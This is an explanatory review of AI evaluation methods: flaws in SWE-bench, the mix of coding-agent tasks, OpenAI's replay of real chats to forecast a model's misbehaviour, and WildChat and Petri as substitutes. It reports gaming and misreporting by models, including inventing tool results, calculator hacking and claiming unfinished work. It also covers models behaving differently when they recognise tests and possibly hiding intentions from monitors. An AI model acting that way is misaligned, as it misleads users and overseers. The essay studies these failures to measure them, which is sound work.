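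In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 with clear descriptions and fair tests. The result, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard measure of progress in AI coding. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that nearly half of its tasks come from Django and that, according to an Amazon analysis, 87% are bug fixes. The reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code could finish about 90% of the tasks in less than an hour. Brand and Denain attribute this to how the tasks were selected. Accepted changes that come with tests tend to fix small, isolated bugs, and the reviewers removed vague requests that a programmer with more context might have solved.

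### How the benchmark stands in 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. One task's tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the issue never mentions. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain estimated. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of some official fixes from memory.

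OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because a new audit suggested that about 30% of the public tasks were broken too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes the problem to the source material. People write issues and pull requests to work with each other, often over long discussions, so the description, code and tests don't always form a self-contained task.

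Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI companies still publish scores on both benchmarks, sometimes with a footnote about memorization. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models. This could fix the broken tests and reduce memorization, but the mix of tasks would then depend on what those developers thought to include.

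### What people ask coding agents to do

JetBrains, which makes code editors, has records of what programmers ask for in its products. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) studied 4,782 sessions between software engineers and a coding agent. A language model sorted the roughly 14,000 user messages into 16 task types.

In 50.9% of the sessions, the user sent only one message, so SWE-bench's single request is not unusual in itself. The researchers focused on the 33% of sessions with at least three messages, which contained roughly 70% of all messages.

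In the long sessions, bug fixes made up 25.9% of messages and new features 18.9%, but these two types cover 93.8% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Another 9.7% of the session messages were general programming questions, and 6.1% asked how the project's own code works. The engineers also asked the agent to plan changes, review and reorganize code, and run commands.

They often switched between these types within a session. Someone might request a feature, ask how the existing code behaves, discuss a plan and then ask for a review. Their first messages averaged 31 words and later ones 16 to 19, whereas an issue in the original SWE-bench averages 195 words and has no follow-up.

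The labels are uncertain because three models that classified the same 100 sessions agreed on only 76% of them on average, and there were no human labels to check against. But classification errors are unlikely to explain the 49-percentage-point gap between the benchmark and the sessions.

The researchers applied the same classifier to 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections, again looking at those with at least three messages. SpecStory, which contains sessions exported from code editors, was closest to the JetBrains data but had more planning. DataClaw, which contains sessions contributed by users, consisted largely of short operational instructions. Running commands and planning dominated SWE-chat. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single mix is realistic for every purpose, and that benchmark builders should specify which users they have in mind and measure what those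 users do. Their comparison of the three collections is qualitative, so it doesn't show how large the differences are.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected coding sessions from public repositories whose developers had installed a tool to record them, and they warn that these developers are early adopters. About 69% of the data comes from a single product, Claude Code. Using their own list of eight categories, they found that the most common specific request was to understand existing code, at 18.2%, while 31.5% of prompts fell under "other". The most common request in a collection can therefore depend on the list of categories as well as on the users.

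### Splitting tasks to match a measured pattern

Because writing a new benchmark for every group of users would be expensive, Slinko and colleagues propose SWE-TaskFlow, which keeps an existing benchmark's code, requested changes and tests but alters the conversation. A language model splits each issue into three messages, which must preserve every requirement and add none. Another step produces up to three questions about the project's code, each with a hidden reference answer and a script that gathers evidence for it. A program then chooses how many questions to include and whether to place them before, between or after the three messages.

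To measure how closely the result matches the target sessions, they use the score

TFAS = 100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3)

S_L compares the number of messages per session, S_T the task types, and S_R the transitions from one type to the next. Each S is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks score 0 because they each have one message and the target sessions have at least three. Splitting the issues raises the score to 59.6, and adding questions raises it to 77.8.

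Much of the second increase comes from making the sessions longer. Questions about the code make up nearly 18% of the messages in the final version, about three times their share in the JetBrains sessions. The method does not yet add planning, code review or commands to run, and it is unclear how a program could check responses involving planning or review.

In a pilot, four models attempted 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, with the whole issue in one message and with the issue split across three messages. Splitting the issue about doubled the cost but did not consistently raise or lower the share of tasks solved. The differences were mostly about as large as those between repeated runs. The pilot ran each version three times and used no significance tests, so it could have missed a small effect.

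This result doesn't contradict the claim that composition changes scores, because both versions were scored only on the same 700 coding tasks. The pilot tested how the request was delivered, which affected the cost far more than the success rate. To test the effect of composition, the researchers would have to grade planning, reviews and the other missing task types and include them in the score.

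Removing information from a request has a clearer effect. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from SWE-chat with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. It found that 88% of the real requests stated just the problem, sometimes with minor extras such as a link, compared with only 7% of the benchmark descriptions. The team rewrote 381 tasks to match the real requests and gave both versions to seven models. Every model did worse on the realistic version, by 6.4 percentage points on average. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but the models it overtook had been within about a point of it, so chance could explain the change.

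The two experiments are compatible, because SWE-TaskFlow preserves all the requirements and RealSWE leaves some out. For bug fixes, a statement of the desired behaviour was worth about 8 points, while steps for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference. Part of the 6.4-point drop may come from the grading, since a hidden test can still check a detail that the shortened request omits. In a real session, the user could supply that detail in the next message. The drop may therefore overstate how much worse the models would do in practice.

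### Choosing tasks from recorded requests

Another approach is to build tasks from recorded sessions. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, group messages that share a goal and turn them into runnable tasks. Their public benchmark contains 242 of these tasks. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, do more to match the mix of requests. They sampled 20,000 sessions from an online coding agent's traffic in June and July 2026, about the same number each day, and identified 14,603 as related to code.

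Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each session on six lists: broad and detailed task type, usage scenario, broad and detailed technical domain, and the user's role. The six lists have 171 categories in total. A program then selected 300 candidates:

1. It multiplied each category's share of the coding sessions by 300 and rounded the result to get a target.
2. For every session not yet selected, it added up the unfilled fractions of the targets for that session's six labels.
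3. It picked the session with the highest total, updated the counts and repeated the process until it had 300.

Screening reduced these to 129 tasks. A language model voted five times on each candidate, and people decided the borderline cases. A second round of selection again took the category shares into account. The team used other agents to rebuild the user's files and software as they were before the session. Because these requests have no official solution, a judge model grades the results for accuracy, code quality and user experience.

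Shi and colleagues compared the coding sessions with 1,531 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. Bug fixing made up 67.4% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 13.8% of the coding sessions that had a task-type label and 13.9% of the labelled candidates.

They also calculated the total variation distance on each list, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between category shares. It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no category in common. The distances ranged from 0.23 on broad technical domain to 0.79 on detailed task type for SWE-bench, and from 0.006 to 0.023 for the 300 candidates.

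The candidates' low distances are unsurprising, because the program selected them to match the same categories. SWE-bench's distance on broad task type looks too large. Nearly half of the coding sessions had no task-type label, and the calculation appears to treat them as a separate category that SWE-bench lacks. All SWE-bench tasks are programming, compared with 53.1% of the labelled sessions, which gives a distance of 0.47 rather than the reported 0.72. That is still a large difference, and the missing labels don't affect the comparison of bug fixes.

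The published distances describe the 300 candidates, not the final 129 tasks. The screening removed trivial edits, simple lookups and requests that depended on private files or internal systems. Like the filters behind SWE-bench, the screening favours work that makes sense on its own and can run on someone else's computer. The final mix may therefore be further from real traffic than the candidates were, although the second round of selection was meant to prevent this.

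Matching the traffic gives common requests their proper weight but leaves very few rare ones. A category that makes up 0.2% of sessions has a target of 0.6 tasks among 300 candidates, which rounds to one or none. If one such task survives the screening and a model passes it, the formula from the first section rules out only failure rates above 95%. Slinko and colleagues recognize this problem in their method and recommend separate tests, each with its own task count and score, for rare requests with serious consequences, such as commands that delete data or reviews of security-critical code.

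## Replaying past chats to predict a new model's failures at OpenAI

The people in public chat logs may not resemble a chatbot's other users, but OpenAI can use its own production traffic. In June 2026 it published a method that takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses these replies to forecast the new model's misbehaviour rate, the share of its responses that show a defined unwanted behaviour.

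This is probably the strongest case for testing with logs. The prompts come from largely the same people who will use the new model, so their distribution should be close to the target distribution. OpenAI can also check the forecast after release by measuring how often the model misbehaves with real users. WildBench and Arena-Hard had no such measurements and could only compare their results with Arena's votes.

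### From old chats to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one it keeps the conversation prefix, which is the part of the chat up to and including that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting that imitates the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
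4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions that a judge model will use to detect each one. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same judge grades replies from production traffic, and the team compares the two rates.

Williams and colleagues write r_c(X → Y) for the rate of misbehaviour c when model X replies to prefixes from model Y's traffic, and r_c(X) for the rate when people use X itself. The forecast assumes that these rates are about equal. In the weighted average from the first section, the shares of each type of request come from the old traffic and the scores come from the new model. Because OpenAI samples messages rather than users, the forecast estimates how many bad replies ChatGPT will produce in total, not how many a typical user will see.

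The method regenerates only one reply in each chat, so the earlier replies in the prefix come from the old model. If the new model tends to lead users into trouble gradually, over twenty turns, one reply may not show it. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments were preliminary.

### The trial on four models

The trial used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of four models, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic in March 2026, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven, including hate, help with self-harm and encouraging emotional dependence, concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow or responses that harm vulnerable users. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing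 search results. GPT-5 Thinking was the judge for all 20 categories.

The sample includes only chats from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT doesn't keep in the user's history), ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, requests from other companies' software, sessions with the coding agent Codex, chats by OpenAI's employees and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. People may well choose a Temporary Chat for the subjects they find most sensitive. The check after release applies the same exclusions, so it can't show whether a model behaves worse in the missing chats.

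The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, before the release. It then improved the replay system and registered new forecasts on April 20, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. The main results use the April forecasts, which were still blind because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. The forecasts for the older models are retrospective.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a standard safety test made of real user prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the 20 categories. The other assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one.

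### Which failures would become more common

Across three releases, disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). Replay's accuracy was 84% when the team included the categories that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover.

The gap between 92% and 54% depends heavily on one category. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model had a 0% failure rate on the test, so it predicted no change. This is a real weakness, because a test that every model passes can't detect a deterioration. But replay's three correct predictions for extremism were also fragile. One was a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies. If each forecast rests on roughly 200,000 replies, as the sample sizes suggest, that rise amounts to about one reply.

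Excluding extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Their results differed only for violent wrongdoing, in two separate releases. For the 14 changes smaller than 1.5-fold, replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. OpenAI reasonably cares more about large changes, but nobody knows before a release which changes will be large.

Replay probably predicts direction better, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. Replay also doesn't need a separate set of prompts for each kind of failure.

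### How close the rates were

Replay directly estimates the rate of a failure in ordinary traffic, which Challenging Prompts has no natural way to do because its prompts are deliberately difficult. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies.

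| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts as true despite its own doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
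| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The best result is for tool use, where GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast was within 5% of the true rate. A developer who saw that forecast in time could have delayed the release or retrained the model.

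Replay underestimated failures in eight of the eleven categories for disallowed content and harm to vulnerable users. Underestimating is the more dangerous error for a company deciding whether to release a model.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. This is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation with actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

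These rates are all shares of total replies, so they combine how often a subject comes up with how badly the model handles it. The rate for unsafe help with self-harm is 3.7 per 100,000. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 50 messages in 100,000 show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If that estimate also holds for these chats, and every failure came in reply to such a message, the model failed about 7% of them. The calculation is rough, but it shows why a low failure rate across all traffic is poor evidence of how well the model responds to people in a crisis.

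### Replay against the assumption of no change

The results didn't support the team's main hypothesis that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than assuming no change. Replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66, where researchers usually look for a value below 0.05).

The average comes from a score called negative log-likelihood. If K of N replies show a misbehaviour and the forecast rate was p, the loss per reply is

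L = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The loss grows as the observed count becomes less likely under the forecast. Common misbehaviours tend to affect the average more, because they produce larger counts.

The overall result depends on three categories. Replay did much worse than assuming no change on calculator hacking and on claims the model presented as fact despite its own doubts, but much better on invented tool results. Across the other 17 categories combined, assuming no change did only slightly better.

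Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which favours a forecast of no change. Replay had a smaller error than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. The split is useful, but the first group favours replay because it includes only categories where "no change" was a bad forecast.

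During the analysis, the team also corrected an error in the registered data, which listed GPT-5.2's rate for dubious facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The error had favoured replay, and correcting it raised the comparison's p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

Replay forecast the rates better than Challenging Prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The team got rates from Challenging Prompts by fitting a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the results of three earlier models in each category, and three points are very few for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt in the non-violent wrongdoing category, and the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 when the true rate was 11.4.

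The team also found an error in its Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. Replay had originally done better in 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.006), but correcting the error weakened that advantage. Williams and colleagues therefore say the final result isn't confirmatory. The March 6 forecasts, the only ones OpenAI made before the release, were not significantly better than predicting no change (p = 0.64) or using Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13).

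### An imperfect copy of ChatGPT

Replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, a form of cheating in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been much closer.

Such an error can have two causes. People may have written different requests to GPT-5.4 than to GPT-5.2, so that the old prefixes were out of date. Or the replay system may have differed from the live product in some way that changed the model's behaviour. To separate them, the team also had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own traffic after release. The ratio of forecast to actual rate is then a product of two parts:

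r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

In the first bracket, the model and the replay system are the same and only the prefixes differ, so it measures the effect of outdated requests. The second compares the replay system with the live product on requests from the same traffic. The two terms can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The largest errors came mainly from the replay system. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the imperfect copy must therefore account for a factor of at least 8. The team suspects the main reason was that it generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a problem it has since fixed.

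This is good news for testing with logs, because it suggests that a recent log of a company's own users has nearly the right mix of requests. A company can also repair its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask next year. But the test covers one product and models released a few months apart, so it doesn't show that an old log would still work after a major change in what the product can do.

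The mix may have mattered somewhat, even over a few months. GPT-5.2's prefixes ended on January 31, almost six weeks before the GPT-5.4 sample began. In many categories, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's built-in instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused all of this variation. Williams and colleagues think prefixes from only the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts.

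### Simulated tools for coding agents

An ordinary chat is fairly easy to replay because the model needs little besides the text. A coding agent's session is harder to replay because the agent may call tools hundreds of times to read files, run programs and contact other computers. Those files have often changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

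Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. When the agent asks to read a file or run a command, the imitator writes what the tool would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own employees, originally with GPT-5.4, which they replayed with GPT-5.5. The imitator could use four sources of information:

- the original session, so that an identical request gets an identical answer
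- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool requests and responses from other sessions
- network services that it could read but not change

The team checked the realism by giving a program based on GPT-5.4 the real and simulated endings of a session in random order and having it pick the real one. The program picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all four sources, which is about what guessing would give. The team had tried to strengthen the program over eight rounds, but a better detector might still find differences.

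Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself gives more useful evidence. The simulated misbehaviour rates were similar to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories in the simulation.

The original session helps less when the new model takes a different route, because the imitator then has to invent more. New models are most likely to take a different route on tasks where they have improved. The sample also included only sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, and OpenAI's engineers are not typical programmers. They are the right people to sample, though, for judging the risk of using a model inside the company. OpenAI still uses this method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour from a simulation of internal Codex traffic.

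### Chats that don't look like tests

A further advantage of replay may be that a model is less likely to recognize it as a test than an invented scenario. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently, which would make the result a poor guide to ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model read each transcript and classify it as real use or a test. They searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. They also searched for "metagaming", reasoning about how someone might be checking or grading its behaviour. OpenAI counts such reasoning as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the checks.

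| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chats | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed chats | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming here means covertly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each standard test as tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real chats it mistook for tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

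The similarity between real and replayed chats is unsurprising, because a replayed chat is a real one with a new last reply, but it does confirm that the replay system leaves no obvious traces in the text. The first column overstates the problem with standard tests. On SWE-bench, the copy recognized every transcript when asked, but the model never mentioned an alignment test while working on the tasks.

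The comparison doesn't include Challenging Prompts. Those prompts also come from real users, so there is no reason to think GPT-5.2 recognizes them as a test as easily as it does SWE-bench. Replay's better forecasts of direction are therefore probably due more to the mix of prompts than to hiding the test.

### Worse behaviour in tests than in real use

A later OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared agents' choices in safety tests with their choices in similar situations in real use. In these situations, an agent working on a long task runs into an obstacle, such as a warning or restriction, and has to decide how to respond. All six models had lower success rates in the tests. People who worry about test recognition usually expect the opposite, that models behave better when they think someone is watching.

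The models that most often misstated the test's purpose had the largest gaps. Hsu and Arnesen then tried changing what the models believed. Telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed the success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose changed it in the other. For instance, a model that thinks the test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would heed in real work.

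If this explanation is right, a safety test with an artificial setting can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Developers might then work on failures that seldom happen outside the test. Adjusting the scores by a fixed amount wouldn't help much, because the gap varies from model to model.

The effect of announcing a test may not be small for newer models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34% without it. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

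Anthropic's audits suggest that recognizing a test increasingly influences what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that, in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signals linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Replaying real chats reduces this uncertainty for the requests that people already make.

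### Failures that old chats can't show

The check after release is the method's best feature, but it can't catch errors that affect the forecast and the outcome equally, because the same judge grades both. If the judge overlooks half of all cases of a subtle deception, both measured rates are half of what they should be and the forecast still looks accurate. For the dishonest behaviours, the judge also reads the model's reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

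Old chats also lack requests for things that only the new model can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work for long periods failed in ways that existing tests had missed, and recommends that tests match the mix and length of real tasks.

A new model can also fail in a new way on an old request, and replay can catch such failures. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI later established that the automated audit would have found it before the release. This is the only example. For GPT-5.4, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. It had calculated that it could rule out any kind more frequent than about 2.9 per 100,000. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The calculation assumes that the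 audit never misses a kind of misbehaviour that occurs ten times or more, and one success with calculator hacking is weak evidence for that.

Sample size is another limit. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random million. But ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure in one of every ten million messages would happen about 250 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky chats and correcting for it afterwards, and OpenAI keeps its adversarial tests for failures too rare to show up in a replay.

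## Using WildChat in place of private user traffic

OpenAI can replay its users' chats because it stores them. Academics, governments and safety organizations don't have such data, so they need a public substitute to check OpenAI's forecasts or make their own for another company's model. WildChat is the obvious candidate, but its first release dates from 2023–2024 and its users were unusual, which are good reasons to expect poor results.

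### A check against real misbehaviour rates

OpenAI can test WildChat as a substitute for private traffic because it can estimate how often its models misbehave in real use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had five OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) write a new last reply to each. GPT-5 Thinking checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the results with rates estimated from roughly 200,000 or more real ChatGPT conversations per model.

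Across all models and categories, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. If a failure's real rate is 30 in 100,000 replies, the prediction could be anywhere from about 3 to 330. That is precise enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but not to detect that a failure's rate has doubled.

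As with OpenAI's private forecasts, part of this correlation exists because some failures are always more common than others. Comparing models within a single category is a harder test. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by real rate and by WildChat rate in each of 18 categories, and the mean rank correlation was 0.57 (p = 0.00002). GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat prompts and in real use, even though WildChat users wrote those prompts to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

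In a smaller analysis of only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predictions by Williams and colleagues were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private chats. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures aren't interchangeable with those for five models.

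An outsider who knows the previous model's real rates could assume the new model's rates will be the same. For GPT-5.4, this assumption is off by a factor of about 1.8 on average (geometric mean), compared with 2.44 for WildChat. This is only one release, and many rates barely changed in it, but it suggests that WildChat is most useful for models whose developers publish no real rates.

### How a wrong mix affects the forecast

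The formula for a weighted average helps explain why old chats from unusual users work as well as they do. Suppose that a failure occurs only on one type of request, k, and that a model fails on a share f_k of those requests. Its real rate is then ChatGPT's share of such requests times f_k, and the forecast is WildChat's share times f_k. Dividing one by the other gives

forecast / real rate = w_k(WildChat) / w_k(ChatGPT)

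If a type of request is more common in WildChat than in private traffic, the forecast is too high by the same factor for every model, whatever the model's failure rate. For example, if requests for erotica were three times as common in WildChat as in ChatGPT, the forecast for sexual content would be three times too high for every model, but the models would still be in the right order.

In practice, the order was only partly right. Requests of the same type can differ between WildChat and private traffic, and ChatGPT's own mix of requests changed between one model's release and the next. Chance also affects the counts of rare failures. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 real replies, so even a sample of 100,000 with exactly the right mix of requests would contain about four cases, and could easily contain two or six.

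If the ratio of shares is fairly stable, outsiders could correct for it. They would replay WildChat with a model whose real rates are public, calculate the error in each category, and apply the same corrections to the next model's results. Neither study reports trying this.

### Tools and long tasks

WildChat has little to offer on failures that arise when a model uses tools or works through a long task. Sheahan and Carroll marked six of their categories as closest to such agentic work:

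- claiming to have finished work that isn't finished
- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

The errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the other categories.

That figure probably exaggerates the typical error. 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11, so a few very large misses must account for most of that figure. In the three-model analysis, the average error for the group of categories that includes these six was only 2.5 times, about the same as for all categories together. One possible explanation is calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The real rates for o3 and GPT-5 were presumably close to zero, and dividing by such a small number gives a huge ratio.

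Sheahan and Carroll also found significantly larger errors for the six categories when they used negative log-likelihood. But that measure gives more weight to common failures, and the four most common failures in GPT-5.4's traffic are all among the six. WildChat is probably a worse guide to these six categories than to the rest, though the typical difference is much smaller than 37 times.

The prompts give a reason to expect some weakness. About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single message that only greeted the model. The greetings matter little, since removing them would raise every measured rate by about 3%. The shortage of long tasks is more serious, because a model can hardly misreport an hour of work in a conversation that doesn't ask for it.

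Even the real rates in this comparison come from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much rarer than in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The results therefore don't show how well any public chat log would predict the behaviour of coding agents.

Researchers can add the kinds of prompt that WildChat lacks by using other datasets. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests how well explanations of a model's behaviour hold up in experiments, uses a pool that is 91.3% WildChat. The other 8.7% is transcripts with tools or developer instructions, taken from three other public datasets. To limit WildChat's many automated requests, the paper keeps at most five prompts that begin with the same 100 characters. The pool covers more situations than WildChat alone, but nobody measured how often users make the requests in it, so misbehaviour rates on the pool would not predict real rates.

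### Judging without the model's reasoning

OpenAI's judge could read the models' reasoning, which outside evaluators usually can't see. This hardly matters for harmful content, because the harm is in the reply. It matters more for dishonesty, because OpenAI counts a fabricated fact as dishonest only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. Without that reasoning, an evaluator may not be able to tell a lie from an honest mistake.

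When Sheahan and Carroll repeated their analysis with a judge that saw only the tool calls and final replies, the average error rose from 3.6 to 4.0 times. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. In the three-model analysis, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.115). Outsiders can thus get a rough estimate for most categories, but their estimates for concealed uncertainty aren't very reliable.

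Outside researchers face another disadvantage that this comparison doesn't capture. The WildChat replies came from the same full system as ChatGPT's replies, including its safety measures. A university researcher who sends WildChat prompts through the API tests the model without that system, and may get different rates even with the same prompts and an equally good judge.

### The agreement with Petri

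WildChat also lets anyone give the same prompts to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies. They dropped OpenAI's list of categories because companies disagree about what a model may say, and instead used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They didn't have the other companies' real rates to check their results against, so they compared their ranking with one from Petri.

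Petri is a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 for testing models in invented situations. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, for example one in which an AI system reads a company's email and discovers wrongdoing. An auditor model then plays the users and simulates the tools over many turns, adapting to what the tested model does. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception, self-preservation and power-seeking. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

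For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order. If there were no ties, the two lists match except for one model that is two places higher or lower. This agreement is surprising because one ranking uses short chats with a 2023 chatbot, and one would expect the other to measure something quite different.

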